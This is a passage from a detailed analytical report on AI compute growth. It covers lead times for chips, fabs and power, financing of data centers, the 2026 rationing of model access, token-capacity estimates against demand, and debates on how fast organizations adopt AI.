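The first concerns investors. A thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows what it would earn. When Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns after each one.

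The second part is that each step takes longer than the last, because a bigger project requires slower kinds of construction. The table gives their estimates.

| A lab's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of purchased chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1 to 2 years |
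| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data center or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of an existing fab | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4 to 5 years |

Investment rises 10,000-fold, or four tenfold steps, from the top of the table to the bottom, and the lead time rises by four to five years. This is the basis for their rule that each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year.

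Lead times that keep getting longer do slow growth. OpenAI's compute had been growing 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If the lead time also grows by a year with each tenfold increase, each increase takes 3.9 years, and growth slows to about 1.8-fold a year.

Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute. They expected it to reach $1 trillion around 2030 if it grew 2.2-fold a year, and around 2035 with longer lead times. The first date is roughly right, since growing 67-fold from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 5.3 years and ends in early 2031. But their rule adds one year of delay per tenfold increase, and 67-fold is only 1.8 tenfold steps, so the delayed date should be late 2032 rather than around 2035.

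They don't show how they got to 2035. They probably added the full lead time of a new fab, four to five years, to 2030. That would count some of the wait twice, because the 2.2-fold trend comes from a period when labs were already waiting for data centers. Only the additional wait should push the date back.

Their point about investors could also support the later date of 2035. Suppose investors fund the first tenfold increase, wait about three years for it to be built, and watch the returns for half a year before funding the next, which takes about five years because it needs new fabs. Another half-year of watching returns brings the date to late 2034. So 2035 is plausible if investors insist on seeing each stage's returns before funding the next. If they commit earlier, so that the stages overlap, the arithmetic supports 2032 or 2033.

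Edelman and Ho also mention a milder possibility, that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, although the rest of their argument uses a year. Spending would reach the trillion-dollar mark in spring 2032 at eight months, and in the second half of 2031 at four. The date therefore varies by about four years depending on how fast lead times grow, which nobody has measured well.

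They list several reasons why the effect could be smaller. Investors may learn to judge returns before a system is running. Builders can cut lead times, as xAI did in Memphis, or apply for permits before they have the money. They also limit the claim to a lab's total compute. A lab could keep increasing the size of its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its compute. The effect could also be larger, because they left out some possible constraints, such as the time it takes to train workers.

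### How the forecast has held up

The slowdown has not reached the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by late 2026 OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Both rates exceed the 2.2-fold trend that Edelman and Ho expected to slow. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

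Capital spending by the big cloud companies has also held to its trend. They spent $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the trend continues, they will spend $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

One year is a short test, because companies had ordered much of the capacity that arrived in 2026 before Edelman and Ho wrote. The labs have also been growing partly by taking a bigger share of the world's compute, which requires no new fabs but can't go on for long. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If its spending keeps tripling each year while the whole industry's grows by about 70%, it would need half of the world's compute some time in 2028. After that it could grow only a little faster than the industry.

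Epoch AI notes that the industry already spends so much that producing compute much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy.

In their table, Edelman and Ho expected new fabs to become necessary when a lab had invested about $300 billion. The fabs were needed sooner, which strengthens their case. The same fabs serve every lab and cloud company, so TSMC was already building additional 3-nanometer fabs in 2026, when the biggest lab's yearly budget was a sixth of that amount. Edelman and Ho also put power plants at two to three years, but a large gas plant ordered today takes five to seven.

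### Which input has been scarce

In 2023 and 2024, AI companies couldn't get enough chips, mainly because packaging and memory were in short supply. In a 2024 study of how far AI training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI expected electricity to become the first limit later in the decade, followed by chip manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and memory were still the bottleneck in 2025.

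The venture investor Tunguz has collected remarks by executives that show the shortage shifting. In February 2025 Altman said OpenAI was "out of GPUs". In October Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, said he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", because the company lacked finished buildings with power. By February 2026 Alphabet's Sundar Pichai was citing power, land and supply chains, and Lip-Bu Tan of Intel expected no relief until 2028.

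A month later Patel argued that the main limit had moved back to chips, including memory. Packaging plants, data centers and power supplies take less time to build than fabs, so builders had begun to catch up. The fabs had little phone and computer chip capacity left to convert to AI chips. Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

These statements describe particular companies, which run short of different things. Around the time Nadella was looking for buildings, Google had data centers to fill but too few of its own chips, so it was buying Nvidia's, according to Patel. The high price of used H100s doesn't show which input is scarce either, because a customer who rents one gets a chip, a place in a building and a power supply, and would pay more if any of them were scarce.

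The pattern fits the differences in lead times. When an input runs short, companies invest in it, and the shortage eases after roughly that input's lead time. Shortages of inputs that take a year or two to expand ease first, and shortages of the slowest inputs last longest. Patel expects ASML's EUV machines to be the remaining shortage by 2028 or 2029.

He estimates that a gigawatt's worth of Nvidia's latest chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer processors, and each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times. That makes 1.1 million passes, and memory and other chips bring the total to about 2 million. A machine that processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 590,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt takes about three and a half machines running for a year.

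ASML makes about 70 EUV lithography machines a year, and Patel expects it to make just over 100 a year by 2030. With the 250 to 300 already in use, chipmakers would then have about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The industry was installing 20 to 30 gigawatts a year when he spoke. Reaching 200 in four years would require growth of 1.6- to 1.8-fold a year. If chips also did 1.4 times as much per watt each year, compute would grow 2.2- to 2.5-fold a year.

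So growth could only just continue at its present rate even if every EUV machine in the world were used to make AI chips. Patel left out improvements in the machines' speed, and ASML has since announced a further expansion for 2028. But phones, cars and ordinary computers will still need some of the capacity.

### Will electricity limit AI in the United States?

Patel doesn't think long lead times for power will slow growth. He counts 16 makers of gas-fired generating equipment, including the three that dominate large turbines, and he expects data centers to also use ship engines, fuel cells, and solar panels with batteries. These cost more, but doubling the price of electricity would only raise the cost of an hour on an H100 from about $1.40 to $1.50. He thinks about half of new data center capacity will have its own power supply by the end of the decade.

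Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) similarly concludes that power shortages will add "months — but not years" to construction. It compares possible sources of power with a high estimate of 100 gigawatts for American AI data centers' needs in 2030. Two turbine makers alone plan to produce more than 200 gigawatts of capacity by then. Solar installations at the 2024 pace would add 200 gigawatts over five years, equivalent to about 40 gigawatts of steady supply. By the Duke University estimate, the existing grid could support another 76 gigawatts of data centers if they cut their use at peak times.

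The paper also disputes the idea that the United States has forgotten how to build power plants. Inflation-adjusted electricity prices have barely moved in 20 years, which suggests that supply stayed flat because customers didn't want more.

The gas figure of 200 gigawatts needs the largest correction. It covers turbines for the whole world, and American customers account for about 20% to 40% of the makers' revenue. That share of the total is 40 to 80 gigawatts. Grid planners count on about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak times, which leaves 32 to 64 gigawatts for all American uses, including homes and factories. Turbines shipped near the end of the decade will also need more than a year of site work before they run. Siemens Energy, one of the two makers, produced 15 to 16 gigawatts in fiscal 2026, less than the 22 Epoch AI had assumed.

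With that correction, gas and solar together provide between 72 and 104 gigawatts, and AI would have to use nearly all of it. The argument that there will be enough power therefore depends heavily on data centers using less at peak times, which nobody has tried at anything like that scale. Epoch AI raises this concern itself.

Those on the other side of the debate point to the electricity grid. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* notes that the Texas grid operator expects to fall short of demand in the summer of 2028, and that PJM, another grid operator, couldn't buy enough future capacity in 2025. The article treats arguments about gas,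 solar and nuclear power as a distraction.

The Texas forecast may be too pessimistic, because the grid operator considers its own official demand figures inflated. The grid could have enough power for the data centers that actually open.

The International Energy Agency's (IEA) World Energy Outlook, published in November 2026, lists delays in grid connections alongside shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, rather than singling out electricity. It projects that data centers could double their power use, from about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 1,000 in 2030, and strain grids, as Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports. AI is responsible for three quarters of the increase in this projection.

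That implies a marked slowdown. AI-focused data centers used about 155 terawatt-hours in 2025, so their use would grow 28% a year to reach about 540 in 2030. It rose 50% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. If compute per unit of electricity keeps improving 1.4-fold a year, the IEA's figures imply that compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, the same as under Edelman and Ho's rule. The match is partly coincidence, since their rule describes one lab and the IEA's figures cover the world. But the IEA has a fair record here, because total data center demand grew 17% in 2025, in line with its projections.

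The two sides disagree most about on-site power. The IEA estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation could be supplying data centers worldwide, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Patel expects hundreds of gigawatts from all on-site sources by the end of the decade. Factories can make perhaps 95 gigawatts of smaller gas turbines for all buyers between 2027 and 2030. Reaching Patel's figure would therefore require most of the power to come from engines, fuel cells and batteries, whose makers would have to expand very quickly.

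Labor is another weak point in the optimistic case. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene data center. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Dylan Patel, estimated that building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 400,000 workers. The US has around 800,000 electricians. Dylan Patel agreed that labor is a huge constraint, but he expects builders to get around it by having factories in Asia assemble whole sections of a data center.

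Rule changes could free up a good deal of capacity. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including power plants, storage and data centers, are stuck in grid connection queues worldwide. It finds that better use of existing lines and more flexible connections could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects go ahead in the near term.

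The largest sites so far support Epoch AI's estimate of "months" of delay. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene all came within about four months of their forecasts. But some tents at Meta's Prometheus campus may wait until 2028 for a gas plant. Developers who start now are likely to face longer delays, because the best sites went first, fewer places with a working substation remain, and the queue for turbines is long.

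### Does the money run out first?

If companies can't borrow enough, the length of the turbine queue matters less. Long lead times make a borrowing shortfall more likely, because companies have to pay for capacity long before it earns anything. Patel notes that a large part of Google's roughly $180 billion budget for 2026 goes to turbine deposits for 2028 and 2029 and to data centers opening in 2027. The faster an industry grows and the longer its lead times, the more it has to spend in advance for each dollar it currently earns.

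In 2025, American spending on AI infrastructure was running at $400 billion a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic together were on track to earn $20 billion, according to Dwarkesh Patel in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Money constrained one company, OpenAI, for a while. Dylan Patel says suppliers refused to sign deals with OpenAI for about four months because they doubted it could pay. The refusals stopped after OpenAI raised $110 billion.

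Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced it would spend $50 billion on American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion in debt that lenders have since provided for this infrastructure, much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged.

Most of the debt pays for chips. A company set up for the purpose is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and lease them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps make the chips, will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the loans. Lenders charge 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that has no guarantee and is repaid last. They release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so they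 never have much more at risk than the equipment is worth.

The other $15.2 billion pays for data centers at five sites, with a total of 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. Five developers own the projects, and each already had land, permits and a power connection, so construction could start in several places at once. Google has promised to cover part of the rent if Fluidstack, which leases the buildings for Anthropic, can't pay.

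Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit, and the near-term evidence for this is good. Revenue growth has also closed some of the gap with spending. The big cloud companies are expected to spend $770 billion in 2026, about seven times the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in August.

The guarantees are weaker than they look, however. Lenders took only 13% of the chip loan without Broadcom's backing, and Broadcom's income depends increasingly on selling AI chips. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic might miss its payments while Broadcom's sales were also falling. Broadcom and two large investment firms want to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost nearly $700 billion, and it's unclear how much of that Broadcom could guarantee.

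The IEA also expects the pace of construction to depend on capital markets, because even the biggest companies can't pay for it all from their own cash. Investors can change their minds within weeks, but construction can't adjust that fast. If lenders pulled back in 2028, the fabs that TSMC started in 2026 would still be opening, and manufacturers would still be delivering the gas turbines that developers reserved in 2025. The supply of compute would probably keep growing for another year or two, and suppliers would be left with the idle capacity they had feared.

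## Is compute supply now the limit on how widely AI is used?

In 2026 a shortage of compute limited people who wanted to run the newest models for hours at a time, many of them to write software. There was plenty of compute for ordinary chat. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could have given everyone on Earth about 200 replies a day from a large open model, if the chips were used for nothing else. At many companies, staff can already use good models but use them only a little, and more data centers would not change that.

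### Rationing in spring 2026

In late March some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude hit a five-hour usage limit within 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowance faster at peak times. It also stopped some outside programs, such as the agent tool OpenClaw, from using flat-rate subscriptions. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* puts the peak at 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. Eastern time on weekdays, and reports that frequent outages drove some business customers to competitors.

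Other companies rationed too. OpenAI set daily limits on its Plus plan and closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free up compute. Google had restricted free access to Gemini 3 after demand surged in November 2025, and OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its paid ChatGPT plan for about a month in late 2023. The shortage was uneven. Axios reported that when Anthropic capped peak use, OpenAI said it would double its own limits.

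Most internet services can charge a flat fee because a heavy user costs little more than a light one. Lennart Heim, a co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American that AI is different because a customer who uses ten times as much costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Companies could raise prices, but Heim thinks they prefer usage limits so that everyone keeps some access. They can also send easy questions to a smaller model, or make the model think less by default, as Anthropic did. Subscribers then get less for the same price, a change that is not reflected in price statistics.

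A usage limit on a flat-rate plan doesn't prove a shortage, because without one the company would lose money on its heaviest users even if it had chips to spare. Limits that tighten at certain hours are better evidence, since they make sense only if the chips are fully used at those hours. They also suggest that the same chips have spare capacity at night, when the company can use them for training.

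Some companies have said how much growth they lost. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in January 2026 that the company's cloud business, which had grown 39% in a year, would have grown more than 40% if it had received all the AI processors Microsoft had recently installed. Microsoft had kept some of them for its own products and research. The lost growth could be small, but "more than 40%" sets no upper limit.

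Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled, from $9 billion to $30 billion, in the months when its customers complained most. The compute shortage may have eased after that. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47% in the third quarter, when the company took in $17 billion, according to *Anthropic Commits $895BN. Quarterly Revenue* (2026), a Ghosts in the Machine news digest that cites CNBC's reading of the company's securities filing. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter and $6 billion in the second, and the third-quarter figure was nearly $10 billion.

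Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its compute in the second quarter and more slowly in the third. If a lack of chips had still been the main limit on sales, each extra dollar of compute should have brought in at least as much revenue as before. But Anthropic may have given more of the new chips to its researchers or cut prices, which could also explain the change. It has also committed about $895 billion to future spending, nearly all of it on compute, which suggests it doesn't expect its current supply to be enough.

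### What it costs to rent a chip

Chip rental prices cover the whole market, unlike usage limits, which reflect one company's decisions. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. In mid-October an index of transactions at specialist AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, but that was based on only 36 listings, and large customers rarely pay the advertised rate. Rents were still rising in November.

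The transaction price is nearly twice Dylan Patel's $1.40 estimate of what it costs to own and run an H100. A rise in rent is also unusual for such an old chip. New chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year, so the rent on an H100 should fall by roughly a third a year if supply keeps up with demand.

Anthropic also agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. If the whole sum were for Colossus 1, the rate would be about $5.70 per H100-equivalent per hour. The true rate is lower because the sum also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

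The deal shows that the shortage was partly due to how chips were distributed among developers, because one could spare an entire data center while another was turning away customers' requests. Rents therefore indicate that somebody values the chips, but not whether the buyer wants them for customers or for research.

### How many tokens the chips could produce

Epoch AI's May estimate is the most detailed public attempt to compare supply with demand. Epoch AI calculated how many output tokens a second the world's Blackwell chips could produce if all of them served Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model at the time. Kimi K2.6 scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The calculation covers 3.4 million chips in about 48,000 racks and assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens a second, near the speed of leading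 commercial models.

The calculation starts with each rack's arithmetic and memory speed, then accounts for two common software methods. The first processes the next group of prompts on arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle while the model writes an answer. The second, speculative decoding, has a small model guess several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in one pass, which raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

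Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model and found that chips reached only about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. Correcting for this cut the estimate for a rack by about a third.

The results depend heavily on prompt length. The last column adds the prompt tokens that the chips must process for each 1,000 tokens of output.

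| Prompt length | Typical use | Output tokens per second | Prompt and output together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | General requests | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 tokens | Average request from a coding agent | 6 billion | about 156 billion |
| 128,000 tokens | Long session with a coding agent | 0.5 billion | about 65 billion |

When the prompt gets 16 times longer, output falls 40-fold, mostly because the chips have to read 16 times as much text to write the same answer. The total amount of text they read and write falls less than threefold.

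The rest of the drop comes from how these models process text. They compare each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a prompt roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Each user's cache of the conversation also grows 16-fold, to around 4.5 gigabytes, and operators can't share one read of it among many users, as they do with the model's weights.

### Comparing that with demand

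Nobody publishes the world's demand for tokens, so Epoch AI estimated it from several proxies. Google has said it processes 1.2 billion tokens a second, a figure that very likely includes prompts. The research newsletter Exponential View put the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second.

If that figure also includes prompts, the last column of the table is the right comparison, and measured traffic needed only 3% to 8% of the capacity of the Blackwell chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute.

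That seems inconsistent with the rationing, but several factors partly explain the difference. The leading closed models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, and Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi is sold near cost, which would make GPT-5.5 almost four times as expensive to serve. Developers also use many chips for research, social media companies use chips to choose posts and advertisements, and some chips had not yet been installed.

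The 8% would rise to more than 100% if all traffic used long prompts and models that needed four times as much compute, half the chips did other work, and demand at the daily peak were twice the average. This is an extreme case, because much of the real traffic is short requests to small models, including Google's search summaries. But it shows that a provider of large models for agents can run out of chips while the world has plenty.

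Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough to buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 1 million output tokens each per day. The world has roughly 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If 47% of all engineers used tokens every day, they would need about 200 million output tokens a second at Meta's rate, or 4 billion at Apple's.

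The Blackwell chips could meet the top of that range with 25,000-token prompts, but would fall far short with 128,000-token prompts. The top figure is weak evidence because $300 a day is the most an Apple engineer is allowed to spend, and the typical engineer may spend much less. The figure also leaves out everyone who isn't a software engineer.

Epoch AI's warning depends more on growth rates than on current levels. It estimates that the capacity to serve a fixed model grows about 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and worldwide, has been growing about tenfold. If both trends continued, the ratio of demand to supply would roughly triple each year, and even a fleet only 8% full would fill up in a little over two years.

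### Where the estimate is weakest

Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, so its estimate of the supply for agents is probably too low. An agent may take 20 to 100 turns to finish a task, according to a talk summarized in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, and it usually resends the whole conversation each turn. If a conversation grows evenly to 50,000 tokens over 50 turns, chips that recompute everything each turn process nearly 1.3 million prompt tokens. If the chips reuse cached results from earlier turns, they process each token only once, or 50,000 in total.

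SemiAnalysis, which tests AI hardware, finds that real agent sessions reuse a very large part of their earlier text, which makes them fundamentally different from tests that use single requests of a fixed length. Epoch AI assumed that 80% of prompt tokens came from a cache when it calculated how many tokens Apple's $300 would buy, but it made no allowance for caching when it estimated supply.

When a chip's fast memory fills up, however, the system discards caches and has to compute them again (TrendForce, 2026). Nvidia released software in March 2025 that moves rarely used caches to cheaper, slower memory, and announced a dedicated storage system in January 2026. Reusing caches therefore reduces the need for processors but increases the need for memory, which has also been scarce.

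The computing work that long prompts require also varies by model. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports its September 2026 measurements of how long four models take to begin answering. For two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, the wait grew with the square of the prompt's length, while for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 it grew almost in proportion to the length. If the computing work also grows in proportion, a prompt 16 times longer would cut output about 16-fold instead of 40-fold.

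The tenfold growth in tokens is probably the weakest part, because it counts every token equally. A token from a small model that summarizes search results may need a tiny fraction of the compute of one from a frontier model. Epoch AI says it doesn't know how much of the growth came from small models. If most of it did, demand for large models may have grown much more slowly than tenfold.

### Why the growth rates differ

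Published estimates of how fast AI capacity is growing range from 2.5-fold to more than tenfold a year. They measure different things.

| Growth per year | What is growing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Arithmetic speed of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | Memory, links between chips, and all software gains |
| 3.4-fold | Tokens that the installed chips could produce from one fixed model | Better models and better serving software |
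| 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for arithmetic alone | Capacity to run agents, in the latest year | Better models |
| About 10-fold | Tokens that companies process | Size and quality of the models |
| About 13-fold | Performance that a dollar buys | Any shortage of the newest models |

The 4.6-fold figure comes from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li (2026) introduced the index behind it in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, because arithmetic speed alone can badly understate how much better a new chip serves a model. Agents spend much of their time waiting for memory, and memory has improved faster than arithmetic in recent chips. Similarly, Epoch AI estimated in May that memory speed across the fleet was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic speed 3.4-fold.

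By October Epoch AI had found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell about 47% a quarter over three years, or roughly 13-fold a year. That is four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell and 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that the price of a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests has fallen exponentially, and treats the fall as a sign that companies are serving models more efficiently. But companies can also lower prices by cutting their profit margins.

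Better hardware accounts for only part of the 13-fold fall, since chips improve by about 1.5-fold per dollar each year. The remaining factor of nearly nine comes from better models, better software and possibly thinner margins. Multiplying that factor by the 2.5-fold growth in compute implies that the supply of AI at a fixed level of quality grows about 20-fold a year, twice as fast as the number of tokens. This rough calculation explains how the newest models can be scarce while AI as capable as last year's becomes abundant.

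Smaller and open models help with limited compute supply. In June Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. A company that can wait half a year can therefore often get today's frontier performance from a model that anyone with enough chips may run. The companies that most need the latest models, such as competing software firms, are the least willing to wait.

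In November 2026, customers paid for 79% more tokens than in October, while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending rose only 8%, after growing 40% in October, and chip rents went up. The world's chip supply can't have grown by anything like 79% in a month, so customers must have used cheaper models, or providers must have had spare capacity. EconoTimes points to sharper price competition.

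### How much people and companies use AI

ChatGPT reached roughly a billion weekly users in less than four years, so compute was evidently not scarce enough to keep people from trying it. However, a survey by economist Alexander Bick and colleagues found that although about 55% of American adults aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI in August 2025, workers used it in only 5.7% of their working hours.

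Surveys of business AI use give different results because their questions and respondents differ. In August 2025, 9.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, up from 3.7% two years earlier. In November 2025, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 88% of the organizations in its global survey used AI in at least one part of their business. The Census Bureau's survey represents all firms, most of which are tiny, while McKinsey's respondents tend to work at larger companies that follow AI. A company could count as using AI in McKinsey's survey if one employee drafts marketing copy with a chatbot.

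McKinsey also found that only about a third of the organizations had begun to spread AI across the company, and that no more than a tenth were expanding their use of agents in any single business function. Few of these organizations were likely waiting for chips, because a company that already pays for a model can usually add users within days.

These surveys are more than a year old, and use has grown since. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that near-daily use had more than doubled. The change was especially fast in mathematics, where Epoch AI found that 25% of preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Authors may also have become more willing to disclose AI use, but the increase is probably too large and sudden for that to explain all of it. Among biology preprints, 17% acknowledged using a language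 model.

### Do organizations set the pace?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread only as fast as people and institutions can change. They distinguish between inventing methods, building products with them, and users adopting those products. Faster lab research shortens only the first step. Companies still have to find out which products work, retrain staff and reorganize their operations.

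Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little until they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which took almost 40 years. In medicine, they point to a widely used program for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this give institutions good reason to test slowly.

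They also doubt that the fast adoption of chatbots means much. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but their use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. On this view, extra compute would make AI cheaper for existing users and do little for people who don't use it.

Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people don't wait for their institutions to adopt AI. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers were already using chatbots at work, regardless of their employers' plans. The mathematics preprints support this argument, because mathematicians don't need permission to try a new model.

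Another reply is that AI agents would require less reorganization than electric motors did. Factories had to be rebuilt for motors, but an agent can in principle use the same email, documents and software as a human colleague. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this argument in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicted AI systems that a company could bring in like remote workers.

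Revenue gives this side some support. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in August 2026, and more than half of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue came from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. But the total doesn't show how many companies have changed the way they work, because a few heavy users can account for a lot of revenue. An engineer who spends Apple's full $300 every working day spends about as much in a year as 300 people on $20 monthly plans.

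Agents also aren't yet good enough for this argument to hold everywhere. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A manager who would have to check everything has a good reason to hold back that is unrelated to chips or old habits. However, one organization's tasks are a narrow test, and models that fall short of that standard can still be worth paying for, as their sales show.

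### Which uses lack compute

Software development has most of the features that make compute the limit on AI use. The work is already text on a computer, tests can show whether the code runs, and one programmer can start using an agent without changing anyone else's job. Demand then grows until something stops it. OpenAI's researchers, who don't pay for their tokens, roughly doubled their use of coding agents each month in the autumn of 2026. By spring, 4 million developers a week were using the company's coding assistant, Codex.

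Video generation also uses a lot of compute, and OpenAI gave up Sora while demand for Codex was surging. Sora's users may have lost access because coding customers were willing to pay more for the same chips. In this way, a shortage can end a use of AI that would have survived if chips were cheaper.

For other uses, the obstacle is another party's consent. Rike and Buchanan report that United Airlines and eBay moved to block AI agents in November 2026. A customer can't use a blocked agent to book a flight or bid in an auction, no matter how many data centers are running. Hospitals, courts and banks have rules about who may make a decision and who is responsible for mistakes, and cheaper tokens don't change those rules.

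Many uses fall between these two groups. A small firm might hand its bookkeeping to an agent at $5 a month but not at $500. The main obstacle is price at first, then trust as the price falls. A fast drop in price, such as the one Epoch AI measured, moves many uses from the first group to the second within a year or two.

If compute were the main limit everywhere, and if organizations were the main limit everywhere, prices and queues should look quite different:

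| | If compute is the limit | If organizations and habits are the limit | Observed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for older chips | Rises | Falls as better chips arrive | Rose about 30% by May and was still rising in November |
| Price of tokens | Rises for the largest models | Falls | Average paid price fell 39% in November |
| Queues | Limits and outages, worst at peak hours | Few | Strict limits in spring, mainly on heavy users |
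| Idle capacity | Almost none | Unused chips and little-used subscriptions | Chips in demand, while many firms barely used the models they had access to |

Chip rents and limits on heavy users fit the first view. Low use inside companies fits the second, as do falling token prices, although better models and software would have lowered those prices even during a shortage. Both views can be true because a small group of heavy users can use up the available compute. Heim's rule of thumb is that ten times as many people, each using AI ten times as heavily, need almost 100 times the compute. Moving a tenth of today's chat users to agents would therefore add far more load than doubling the number of chat users.

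Compute supply could stop being the limit by the end of 2027. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the memory manufacturers expect to ship from 2025 through 2027 could support enough agents running the best current models to work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If a fifth of that compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. AI revenue would reach about $1 trillion by then if it kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently.

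To sell all of that capacity for $1 trillion, companies would have to cut their prices by 62% to 81%. Prices for a fixed level of performance have recently been falling fast enough to drop that much in two or three quarters, so falling prices alone would not necessarily mean a glut. Falling chip rents would be a better sign, especially if agents were still improving. Li and Bye leave open whether demand will grow fast enough, and add that slow data center construction could delay the supply.

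## Could AI research outrun the construction, or speed it up?

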